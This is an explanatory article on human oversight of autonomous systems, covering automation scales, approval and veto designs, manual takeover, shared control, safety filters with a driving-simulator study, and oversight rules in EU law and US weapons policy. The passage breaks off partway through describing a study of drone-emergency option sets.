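# Human-in-the-loop design for autonomous systems: feedback, operator override, trust and safety

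## What human-in-the-loop design means for an autonomous system

A human-in-the-loop system is a machine that can sense, plan or act by itself but needs a person's decision before it takes some or all of its actions. Engineers choose this design when a machine can do most of the work but its mistakes would be too serious to let it act alone. Drones, aircraft cockpits, partly automated cars, hospital diagnostic software and the control rooms of power plants have versions of it. So do AI agents, which are programs that carry out a computer task over many steps. The operator is the person who supervises the system while it runs and can intervene.

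In this field, a system is autonomous if it can carry a task through several steps without a new command for each, even if it isn't clever. How well the operator and the system work together depends mostly on which decisions stay with the operator, what the operator knows when making them, and how early the operator knows it.

### The control loop of a delivery drone

In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone has left its depot for a house 12 kilometres away. After 10 kilometres, flying into a stronger headwind than forecast has used 60 per cent of its battery, or 6 per cent per kilometre. With the wind behind it, the drone would use 3 per cent per kilometre. An operator at the depot supervises this drone and several other drones over a radio link.

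The drone runs a control loop with five steps: sense, interpret, choose, act, observe the result. It senses its battery voltage, position and speed. It interprets those readings by working out the wind, then uses the wind and the charge to work out its range. Delivering the parcel and flying home would take 48 per cent of the battery (12 for the last two kilometres out and 36 for the twelve back), but only 40 per cent remains, so the drone has to choose a new plan. Turning round now would take 30 per cent and leave 10. A rooftop landing pad lies 2 kilometres off the route, across the wind, and reaching it at 4 per cent per kilometre would leave 32. Suppose the software ranks the pad first. The drone acts by turning toward it, then observes whether the charge falls as predicted. If flying across the wind uses 7 per cent per kilometre instead of 4, the next round of the loop starts with less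 charge than predicted.

A person can enter at every one of these steps and does something different at each:

- **Sense.** The operator can supply facts that the drone's sensors miss, such as a crane that went up beside the pad this morning.
- **Interpret.** She can correct the range estimate, because she knows that this battery is old and drains faster than the software assumes.
- **Choose.** She can pick from the option set (the actions the system lets her choose from), reject all of it, or, if the design permits, add to it. Delivering the parcel and leaving the drone in the customer's garden until a van comes would take only 12 per cent, but the software will not list that plan unless somebody programmed it.
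- **Act.** She can take over the steering or order a halt. A halted drone still hovers, though, and hovering drains the battery, so stopping is itself a choice with a cost.
- **Observe.** She can compare the result with the prediction and ground the other drones if the estimates turn out wrong.

An operator can intervene in an autonomous system without taking full control of it. If she nudges a drone sideways while the autopilot holds its height, she and the computer are sharing control. They are trading control when she takes over the whole flight and later hands it back.

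### In the loop, on the loop and fully autonomous

With a human in the loop, a drone proposes a landing pad and waits for the operator to approve it. With a human on the loop, it heads for the pad by itself while the operator watches and can call it back. In fully autonomous operation, it chooses a pad and lands with nobody able to intervene, although someone may read the log afterwards. Waiting for approval drains the battery if the operator is busy or the radio link drops. Acting without approval avoids that delay, but the operator may notice a problem too late to stop the landing.

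These labels fit single functions better than whole machines. The same drone might hold its altitude with no supervision, change its route while an operator watches, and land on private ground only with permission. Saying that a drone has a human in the loop therefore means very little without specifying which action is involved.

Machine-learning engineers also use "human-in-the-loop" in a different sense, for people who help build a model. For example, people might label thousands of photographs to show which rooftops are clear enough for a drone to land on, and the drone's vision software learns from those labels. Their work influences every later landing, but they can't stop a drone from landing. A company could therefore truthfully advertise human-in-the-loop training even if nobody supervised the flights.

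### Ten levels and four stages of automation

The best-known scale for dividing work between person and computer came from undersea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Systems of that period already shared control between person and computer. One experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt by turning it, pulling, and turning again if the pull met too much resistance. The operator could press a stop button at any time or take control by pulling on the stick.

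Sheridan and Verplank arranged such mixtures into ten levels. The table uses the condensed version of their scale from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), with the drone added as an illustration.

| Level | What the computer does | The drone with a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator reads the voltage and flies by hand |
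| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every landing site within range |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the depot and the pad |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends the pad; the operator gives the command |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone flies to the pad after the operator agrees |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone flies to the pad unless the operator objects within 20 seconds |
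| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone lands and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The drone lands; the operator has to ask where it is |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The drone lands and reports only what its software classes as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone lands and accepts no commands |

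Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts a human on the loop. Level 7 also puts a human on the loop if the message arrives while the operator can still change something. At higher levels, the operator can at most read reports.

Endsley and Kiris used a shorter scale in 1995. According to a summary by the research organisation MITRE, its five levels were no automation, decision support, "consensual" AI, "monitored" AI and full automation. The computer makes the decision in both the consensual and monitored modes, but in the consensual mode it acts only if the operator approves, while in the monitored mode it acts unless the operator vetoes the decision.

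Any such scale reduces several facts to one number. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. These stages match the first four steps of the drone's loop, and observing the result is the next round of acquiring information.

Two drones can both be at level 5, waiting for approval before diverting, yet give their operators different information. The first computes its own range and shows its operator only a recommendation. The second shows the battery charge and the wind, and its operator works out the range herself. The first drone's operator has no means to check the recommendation, so if the range estimate is wrong, her approval will probably be wrong too.

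The scale also mixes control with reporting, since levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator is told afterwards. It leaves out how long the operator has to decide and whether she has the facts to do it. On the scale, more automation always means less human control, which is often false. For example, a drone that holds its own position in gusty wind frees the operator to compare landing sites, giving her more say over the flight.

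Experimental evidence supports looking at functions one by one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a study of a dynamic control task, separated generating options from selecting them. When people and the computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone, even though a ladder of automation levels places joint work between the two. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on), but improved performance only slightly. Results from one task cannot settle how to build a drone or a control room, but they do show that the middle of the scale is not necessarily a safe compromise.

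Jamieson and Skraaning go further, reporting from twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. They cite a manuscript still in preparation for this claim, so it deserves some caution, but the studies took place in conditions much closer to real work than most laboratory tasks. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels and stages are a useful vocabulary for stating who does what, but a weak basis for predicting how an operator will perform.

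### Feedback, override, trust and reliance

Feedback is information about state, intention, confidence or results that passes in both directions between system and operator. The drone reports its charge, its plan to divert, its confidence in its range estimate, and later whether it landed. It may also send a takeover request, a signal for the operator to resume control. The operator sends commands, corrections and refusals. Answering "no" tells the drone's software that the pad is unacceptable. Adding a reason, such as "there is a crane beside it", also lets the software drop that pad for every other drone, if it is designed to use the reason.

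A system can give its operator good feedback while receiving almost none from her. For example, an operator might have an excellent live display but no way to get a command to the drone within a minute. This is one way perceived control, meaning how far the operator feels able to decide and to change the outcome, can differ from actual control.

An override is any operator action that rejects, changes or stops what the system proposes or does. Declining the pad, moving the landing point ten metres and taking over the steering are all overrides. The term applies whether or not the operator was right, so declining the pad when it was the best choice is still an override, though a needless one. The system can also overrule the operator through a safety filter, a component that changes an action, including a human's, when it would lead to an unsafe state. Such a filter might block an order to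 fly home when the battery charge will not last.

Trust is the operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain and risky situation, while reliance is what the operator does with the system's output. The two often differ. An operator with nine other drones to watch may accept every suggestion from software she distrusts because she has no time to check. Another operator who trusts the software may verify each landing because company rules require it. Ranking these two operators by their answers to a trust questionnaire would give the opposite order from ranking them by their logged actions.

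In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley treated trust as one influence on whether people use automation, along with mental workload and risk. They found that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ widely. They called overreliance "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. One such failure is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. As a remedy, designers usually aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand.

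### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 preprint by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, tries to give "human oversight" a common meaning across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It separates a task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and step in to reduce risk. The layers describe roles, so one person can hold both. For example, a radiologist who uses software to read a scan is in the task layer, and she acts as an overseer when she notices and corrects a false finding.

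Overseers work in their own loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In the drone's case, the operator sees the charge falling (monitor), judges that the drone may come down over a road (assess), chooses the pad (decide) and sends the command (intervene). In real time, an overseer can halt the system, modify or override its output, or do nothing and let the output stand. Gaube and colleagues add slower forms of oversight around this loop. Developers might notice from a month of flights that the range estimate is too high in cold weather and retrain the model, and a compliance officer might enforce a rule or contract that the drone's owner has broken.

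The framework's preconditions are its more demanding part. Monitoring works only if the relevant information reaches the overseer in time and she notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she needs the capability, including permission, skill and the willingness to act, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. A wind warning that arrives after the drone has passed the pad is too late, however well the operator reads it. Oversight gives only an illusion of human control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

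Human oversight can also succeed to different degrees. The least demanding standard is that a person takes control when the system reaches its limits. A harder one is that the person catches the system's errors. The hardest is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where the overseer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged reliably enough that person and machine together outperform either alone.

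They applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis by filling in a template for each. Filling in the hiring template exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This was useful to find, and it is evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but it is little evidence that using the template reduces harm.

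### Oversight duties in EU law and US military policy

The EU's AI Act turns several of these preconditions into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a form that lets overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters for anything that moves, because stopping can itself be unsafe, as when a drone hovers with only 5 per cent of its battery left.

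Article 14 requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require human approval before each action, so a human on the loop may be enough. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

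These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

US military policy covers only weapons, and it doesn't require a human in the loop either. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment by deciding when, where and how to use a weapon, without manually controlling each shot. The directive also requires realistic testing, an interface that trained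 operators can readily understand, and senior review of certain systems before development and before fielding. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator.

The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, an operator-supervised weapon lets a person monitor and halt its engagements, and an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating rather than replacing the American categories, which people often confuse with one another.

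According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, which puts the deadline at 3 September. A news search covering September returned no report of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest one found.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision to targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The document contrasts current human-in-the-loop systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. That would be a shift from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine's description of current systems, but the Pentagon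 could keep saying it after the shift only if "in the loop" came to include monitoring.

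## Ways of giving the operator power to override

Designers can let an operator override a system in four main ways. The system can wait for approval before acting, announce an action and allow time for a veto, hand over manual control, or continuously combine its own commands with the operator's. The most important difference is what happens when the operator does nothing, since operators are often busy and radio links sometimes drop.

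### Approval before action

With approval, which researchers also call management by consent, the system sends the operator a proposal and, in better designs, the evidence behind it. The delivery drone with a low battery might propose the rooftop pad and show its charge, the wind and the distance. If the operator doesn't answer, the drone doesn't divert. This default is safe only when the decision can wait. A hospital computer can hold a proposed prescription overnight, but a drone's designers also have to decide what it does while it waits for an answer.

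Approval can fail when proposals arrive faster than the operator can check them. Suppose a fleet of drones sends one operator six proposals a minute, and she needs 15 seconds to check each one properly. She can check only four a minute, so the backlog grows by two every minute. After ten minutes, 20 proposals are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes. By then, the drone that sent it may have flown past its landing pad.

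An operator who must review six proposals a minute has at most 10 seconds for each, even if she does nothing else. She will probably start approving them without checking, so the log will show a human decision for every action although nobody has compared the proposals with the evidence. Permission prompts from AI agents can cause the same problem. Employing more operators helps, as does asking for approval only when an action could do serious harm. Even then, operators need spare time because proposals tend to arrive in bunches.

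Operators can also approve bad proposals even when the workload is manageable. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions and permissions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

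Some of these were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself was wrong for the flight. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) gives the example of a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. The others were implementation conflicts, in which the automation carried out an instruction in a way the pilot did not expect, whether by doing too little, too much or something different.

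The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the proposed actions go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at detecting implementation conflicts, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains that changing the landing runway in the 757's flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions the pilot has entered for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet those restrictions. Pilots tend to check for the change they asked for, so they look for the new runway and don't notice the missing altitudes.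 A better approval screen would list everything that approval will change.

Pilots can miss an error even when the information they need to detect it is available in the cockpit. Olson describes a simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it. The page was full of similar-looking numbers. Pilots were also less likely to notice the impossible "descent" when the system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. When the aircraft then climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they presumed faulty. Typing in an altitude by hand takes longer but requires the pilot to read the number.

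Telling operators to be more suspicious of the machine may not help. Olson's 1999 doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control and also when they had low trust in the automation. The second result contradicts the assumption that a distrustful pilot checks more carefully. A second approver may not help much either. Olson's 2001 review reports that the other pilot catches relatively few input errors because both pilots understand the situation in similar ways.

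These findings are good evidence that trained professionals can give uninformed consent. They don't show how often this happens on ordinary flights, because every descent contained a planted conflict. Pilots on ordinary flights meet far fewer conflicts and may be less watchful.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, still prefer approval to a veto for controlling weapons, except when there is almost no time to decide. Both work for a defence contractor, and their essay offers arguments rather than experimental evidence. They think having to consent keeps operators engaged and so reduces automation bias. The 757 pilots also had to consent, but they often did not notice the conflict. A more promising suggestion in the essay is to have the operator work on the decision by criticising the plan or asking what would happen if conditions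 changed.

### A timed veto

With a timed veto, the system notifies the operator of an action it plans to take, then takes it unless she objects before a deadline. Her silence could mean that she agrees, that she never saw the notice, or that her objection didn't reach the system. A log without objections is therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed the actions. Designers can rule out undelivered notices by starting the countdown only after the operator's console confirms receipt.

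A veto gives the operator real control only if the time window is longer than everything she has to do within it:

$$T_{\text{window}} > t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

Suppose a drone will divert to a rooftop pad unless its operator objects within 20 seconds. She takes 6 seconds to notice the message, 8 to understand the reason for the diversion, and 4 to remember the crane beside the pad and decide to object. Pressing the button and sending the command take another 3. Her veto therefore arrives after 21 seconds, one second too late.

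These times vary between people and between moments. If the veto window only matched the average total, roughly half of all vetoes would miss the deadline, so it has to cover slow responses too. But a longer window delays every correct action. When there isn't enough time, the operator has to decide earlier, such as by ruling out unsuitable pads before the flight.

When an operator is overloaded, the actions they don't have time to review go ahead under a veto but wait under approval. If six notices arrive each minute and each takes 15 seconds to check, the operator can check at most four, leaving two actions unreviewed. Waiting is usually the worse failure when a drone must manoeuvre to avoid a collision, but acting without review is usually worse when it would land on private ground or fire a weapon.

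### The dilemma of management by exception

A timed veto is one form of management by exception, in which people step in only when a system isn't working well. The difficulty is knowing when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) examines this problem in a proposed form of air traffic control, where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations.

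Dekker and Woods brought together four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, and gave them a picture of a future radar screen and the proposed rules. In the main scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio just after its crew reported starting to climb. Its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would go next.

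One controller suggested taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and that five miles might be twice the distance needed. Asking every pilot to announce manoeuvres in advance would have given a busy controller too many messages to handle. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled flights in the same airspace, which might have brought them closer together. The group considered a general warning, but nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do, so the warning would have contained little useful information. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all, and the group never agreed on an intervention.

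Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that there is a problem or of which aircraft it will affect, so she has to restrict many flights without being able to justify it. If she waits for the evidence, she has time to instruct only a few aircraft, and she has to control them closely in a situation that is already getting worse. The timing of her intervention therefore affects how many aircraft she controls and how much freedom she takes from their pilots.

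An alarm doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to choose its threshold. A low threshold sets off the alarm before anyone can tell whether the problem matters, while a high one means the controller takes over in the middle of an emergency. The alarm also tends to leave only two modes, with the automation doing everything before it sounds and the person doing everything afterwards.

Software has particular trouble detecting what Dekker and Woods call an exception. A storm in an aircraft's path is an anomaly, but it becomes an exception only if the pilot isn't handling it well or soon won't be. A computer can measure the distance to the storm far more easily than it can judge the pilot's plan.

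Dekker and Woods also doubt that experience would remove the dilemma. After a close call, controllers may start stepping in earlier. But an early intervention leaves no evidence of whether it was necessary, so they may gradually go back to stepping in later, until another close call occurs.

The study had six participants and used a static screen, so it shows how experts reason about intervening but can't measure how often they would fail. The participants couldn't settle on an answer even without a hard time limit, and real controllers would have had to choose while the aircraft were moving.

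Smaller interventions partly solve this problem. In another scenario, controllers thought it would be easier to tell aircraft which area to avoid than to tell each one where to fly. A drone operator could similarly close the airspace around a crane and let each drone plan its own route past.

### Taking over manual control

In a takeover, the operator takes control of the whole task or of one function, such as steering. She may do this because she doubts the system or because it has asked her to. If she has doubts but does nothing, the automation continues. If the system has reached its limit and she doesn't respond, it needs a fallback, such as landing on the nearest pad, because otherwise nobody is in control.

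Takeovers often fail because the operator gets the task when it is hardest, without knowing how hard it has become. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at high altitude. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level, but the displays made this hard to see. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the force they needed surprised them. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before the crew regained control.

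Dekker and Woods recommend that automation keep reporting how much difficulty it is having, so that the operator can investigate before the automation reaches its limit. Cowen and Williams propose something similar, using the example of an unmanned boat whose propeller is tangled in seaweed. The boat can hold its speed by running the engine harder, but its operator should see that this is happening and how quickly the problem is getting worse. Such reports also give the operator more time to prepare than a sudden takeover request would, and driving experiments have measured how much time people need.

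Taking manual control is not always the right way to override automation. In a landing with almost no visibility, the required precision may be beyond a human pilot, who then has to correct the automation by giving it new instructions. Olson cites a survey of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75 per cent of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it, so a large "off" switch wouldn't have solved most of them. The remaining problems concerned difficulty in taking manual control.

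An operator may also try to take over in a way that the system doesn't accept. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. The pilots tried to continue the approach by pushing the nose down. Pushing on the controls did not override the autopilot in this version, so the autopilot kept adjusting the tail to bring the nose up. The pilots didn't realise that the autopilot was opposing them or that they needed to disconnect it. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

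### Sharing control continuously

In continuous sharing, the operator and the machine both act on the controls the whole time. The operator might receive the machine's contribution as a force on the steering wheel, a change in how the vehicle moves or an arrow on a screen. One simple version takes a weighted average of the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{machine}}$$

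Here, $u$ is the command that reaches the vehicle, and $\lambda$ is the machine's share, between 0 and 1.

An operator who does nothing may still affect the steering. Suppose the operator and the machine have equal shares of control, the machine commands a 20-degree turn to the right, and the operator's hands are off the stick. If the software treats a centred stick as a command to go straight, the vehicle turns only 10 degrees. If it treats the centred stick as a sign that the operator is not steering, the vehicle can make the full turn. Designers have to choose one of these meanings and make sure that the operator knows it.

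Averaging can also produce an action that neither the operator nor the machine chose. If the operator steers 10 degrees left around a tree while the machine steers 10 degrees right, averaging the two commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree. Even when the combined command is safe, the operator may not know which movements are hers. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) notes that some lane-keeping systems make a car bounce between the lane markings. These systems reduce lane departures, but some drivers lose confidence in them and switch them off.

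### Hard and soft limits on the pilot

In some systems, the machine can also override the person. Software on many modern aircraft keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. A pilot cannot exceed a hard limit, however much force they apply to the controls. A soft limit resists, usually by making the controls heavier, but a pilot who applies enough force can still exceed it.

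Suppose the boundary is a 45-degree bank and a pilot needs 60 degrees to miss another aircraft. A soft limit would let her make the turn, but a hard limit would stop her at 45. If she were instead startled and banked much too steeply by mistake, the hard limit would prevent the error, whereas she might push through the soft one. A hard limit also lets a pilot move the controls all the way in an emergency without having to judge how much input is safe.

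The case for hard limits therefore depends on how well the designers have foreseen the situations the aircraft will face. It also depends on the sensors, since software acting on faulty sensor data can work against a pilot who is right, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. Olson attributes the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 during a low, slow demonstration flight in France to limits that the pilot could neither understand nor override. The crash is disputable as an argument for soft limits, because raising the nose further at such a low speed might have stalled the aircraft.

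Hard limits also leave the captain legally responsible for the flight without the authority to take every action that might save it. She has to anticipate conflicts with the software, because she may be unable to correct them later. Olson therefore argues that designers should restrict a pilot's authority only where the benefit, such as preventing a stall, outweighs the possible harm, and that training should cover the restrictions that remain.

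Pilots can also lose authority when nothing physically limits their control. In one study that Olson cites, pilots used a flight-planning aid that was too complicated for them to check. They often followed its risky suggestions when it had not accounted for where a storm was heading. They were free to refuse these suggestions but had no good way to tell that they should.

### How a safety filter decides when to intervene

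A safety filter extends envelope protection to any machine for which engineers can define failure. It often has to act while everything still looks normal, because a command can make a later failure unavoidable. Suppose the drone is again 10 kilometres from its depot with 40 per cent of its battery left, and the depot is the only place where it may land. Flying home takes 30 per cent, so it has 10 per cent to spare. Each further kilometre outward uses 6 per cent and adds 3 per cent to the charge needed for the return, which reduces the spare charge by 9 per cent. After about 1.1 kilometres, the spare charge is gone. The drone is still flying normally with 33 per cent of its battery left, but if it goes any farther it can't get home.

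Engineers describe this spare margin with a safety value, $V(x)$, which is the smallest margin the machine will have from its current state $x$ onwards if it is controlled as safely as possible. If $V(x)$ is negative, no series of actions can prevent a failure. A related quantity, $Q(x,u)$, is the smallest margin if the machine takes action $u$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. For the drone, $V$ is 10 at the 10-kilometre point and falls to zero 1.1 kilometres later.

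A last-resort filter waits for that boundary:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{human}} & \text{if } V(x) > 0 \\ \arg\max_{u'} Q(x,u') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

While $V(x)$ is above zero, the filter leaves the human's command unchanged. At zero, it switches to the safest action available, regardless of the human's command. A drone operator could fly outward freely for 1.1 kilometres, and then the drone would suddenly turn for home.

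The smooth filter that Oh and colleagues propose instead looks for the action closest to the human's that satisfies a safety constraint:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \lVert u_{\text{human}} - u' \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(x,u') \geq \gamma V(x), \qquad 0 \leq \gamma < 1$$

The first part measures how far a possible action is from the human's command. The constraint limits how quickly the margin $V$ may shrink. If $V$ is 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.7, the filter allows only actions that keep the margin at 7 or more. At the next step the floor is 4.9 or higher, then 3.4 or higher, so the margin can shrink but never fall below zero. If the human's command satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it.

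The higher the number $\gamma$, the earlier the filter intervenes. At zero, it only requires that the machine stay within the safe region. Oh and colleagues tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 with a computer driver and found that higher values gave a smoother ride but changed more of the driver's input. They used 0.7, which had also felt best when they tried the filter themselves.

If $V$ is exact, a machine that starts inside the safe region provably stays there. Nobody can calculate $V$ exactly for a complicated machine, so Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it over more than three weeks of simulated driving. Their evidence for safety therefore comes from tests rather than the proof.

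The estimate wasn't good enough to use the formula in full, either. When the filter searched all possible actions for the one closest to the driver's, safety was unsatisfactory, so Oh and colleagues had it search only 2,000 points on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest one. In effect, this takes a weighted average of the two commands, as continuous sharing does, but keeps the machine's share as small as the constraint allows.

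A filter also protects only against the failures its designers defined. If a drone's filter checks battery charge but not obstacles, it will allow a command to fly into a crane.

### Testing both filters on 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues compared the two filters in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They assigned 29 people to the smooth filter, 29 to the last-resort filter and 25 to no filter, keeping average driving experience similar across groups. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their assigned filter, if any, and another five without help. In the middle session, all drivers knew only that they might receive AI assistance, which controlled for the effect of expecting it. Both filters used the same neural network to estimate danger, and arrows on the screen showed how they were changing the driver's steering, throttle and braking.

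The table compares the smooth filter with each alternative. "Significant" means that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

| Measure | Against no filter | Against the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Significantly fewer departures from the track and fewer failures overall; no significant difference in collisions | Fewer departures and collisions, but not significantly |
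| Agency (feeling in control) | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Comfort | No significant difference in jerkiness or in drivers' ratings | Significantly smoother by both measures |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The smooth filter intervened for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter, but its changes to the driver's input were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter, which suggests that large, sudden corrections damage perceived control more than frequent small ones do. Perceived control can also stay high while a machine is changing the driver's commands almost a third of the time.

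Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter improves safety without compromising agency or comfort. The study strongly supports the safety improvement over unassisted driving, at least for staying on the track. The claim about agency is weaker because unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control, and a comparison between 29 people and 25 could easily miss a moderate loss of agency. For the same reason, the study doesn't establish that the two filters are equally safe.

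Drivers may also have come to depend on the help. In the last session, without assistance, average lap times got worse in both filter groups but continued to improve in the group that had never had a filter. These differences were not significant either, and ten minutes of assistance is too short to reveal much about long-term skill. The simulator also didn't move, and crashing only reset the car, so drivers in real cars might react differently to a machine that changes their steering.

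### What any usable override needs

Any override is useful only if the operator can reach it, it takes effect in time, and it leaves the system in a safe state.

An override control should be within arm's length and respond to the action that people naturally take under pressure. At Nagoya, pushing on the controls did not work. The operator of a remote machine also needs a working link to it. But a control that is very easy to reach is easy to trigger by mistake, and the Nagoya crash began with an accidental mode change. Designers have to protect against both failed overrides and accidental activation.

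The time available for an override has to cover the machine's response as well as the operator's. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and controlled over a link with a two-second delay travels 30 metres before a command reaches it, and then it still has to brake. Once a crane is 30 metres ahead, the operator cannot stop the drone in time, even if she reacts instantly.

An override can leave the system in a safe state only if the system can still reach one. If the drone may land only at the depot, for example, it might be recalled from 12 kilometres away with 28 per cent of its battery left when it needs 36 per cent to get home. It would come down almost 3 kilometres short, even if the recall order arrived at once and worked as designed.

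## How options are presented and whether they can be refused

An operator can still make the wrong decision about using an override that is within reach, works in time and leaves the system safe. Her decision depends a lot on what the system shows her. Suppose the delivery drone is running low on charge and four plans are physically possible: fly to the rooftop pad, return to the depot, deliver the parcel and wait in the customer's garden for a van, or land in the nearest field. The software could present this decision in at least five ways.

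| Presentation | What the operator sees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of choices | All four plans, in no particular order | She has to compare them all while the battery drains |
| Ranked list | All four plans, with the pad at the top | She may read only the first line |
| Restricted set | The pad and the depot, with the other plans greyed out | She cannot choose the garden, even if it is the best plan |
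| One recommendation | The pad | She has nothing to compare it with |
| Warning without advice | A message that the charge will not cover the planned route | She has to think of a plan herself |

Whether an operator can refuse a plan is separate from how many plans she sees. If the system recommends a single plan but lets her reject it, she can still send the drone somewhere else, whereas she may not be able to if she must choose from a set of three. The ten-level scale of automation does not capture this difference. It ranks suggesting one option (level 4) as more automated than narrowing the options (level 3), although a narrowed set that she must choose from can leave her less freedom than a suggestion.

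### Ten drone emergencies with one, two, four or six actions

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, tested what happens when software takes options away. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who presumably had little experience of flying drones. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated drone flying, with readings such as battery level, altitude and distance to the next obstacle. Ten seconds before the end of each video, a sound announced an emergency, such as a camera failure or trees ahead, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings.

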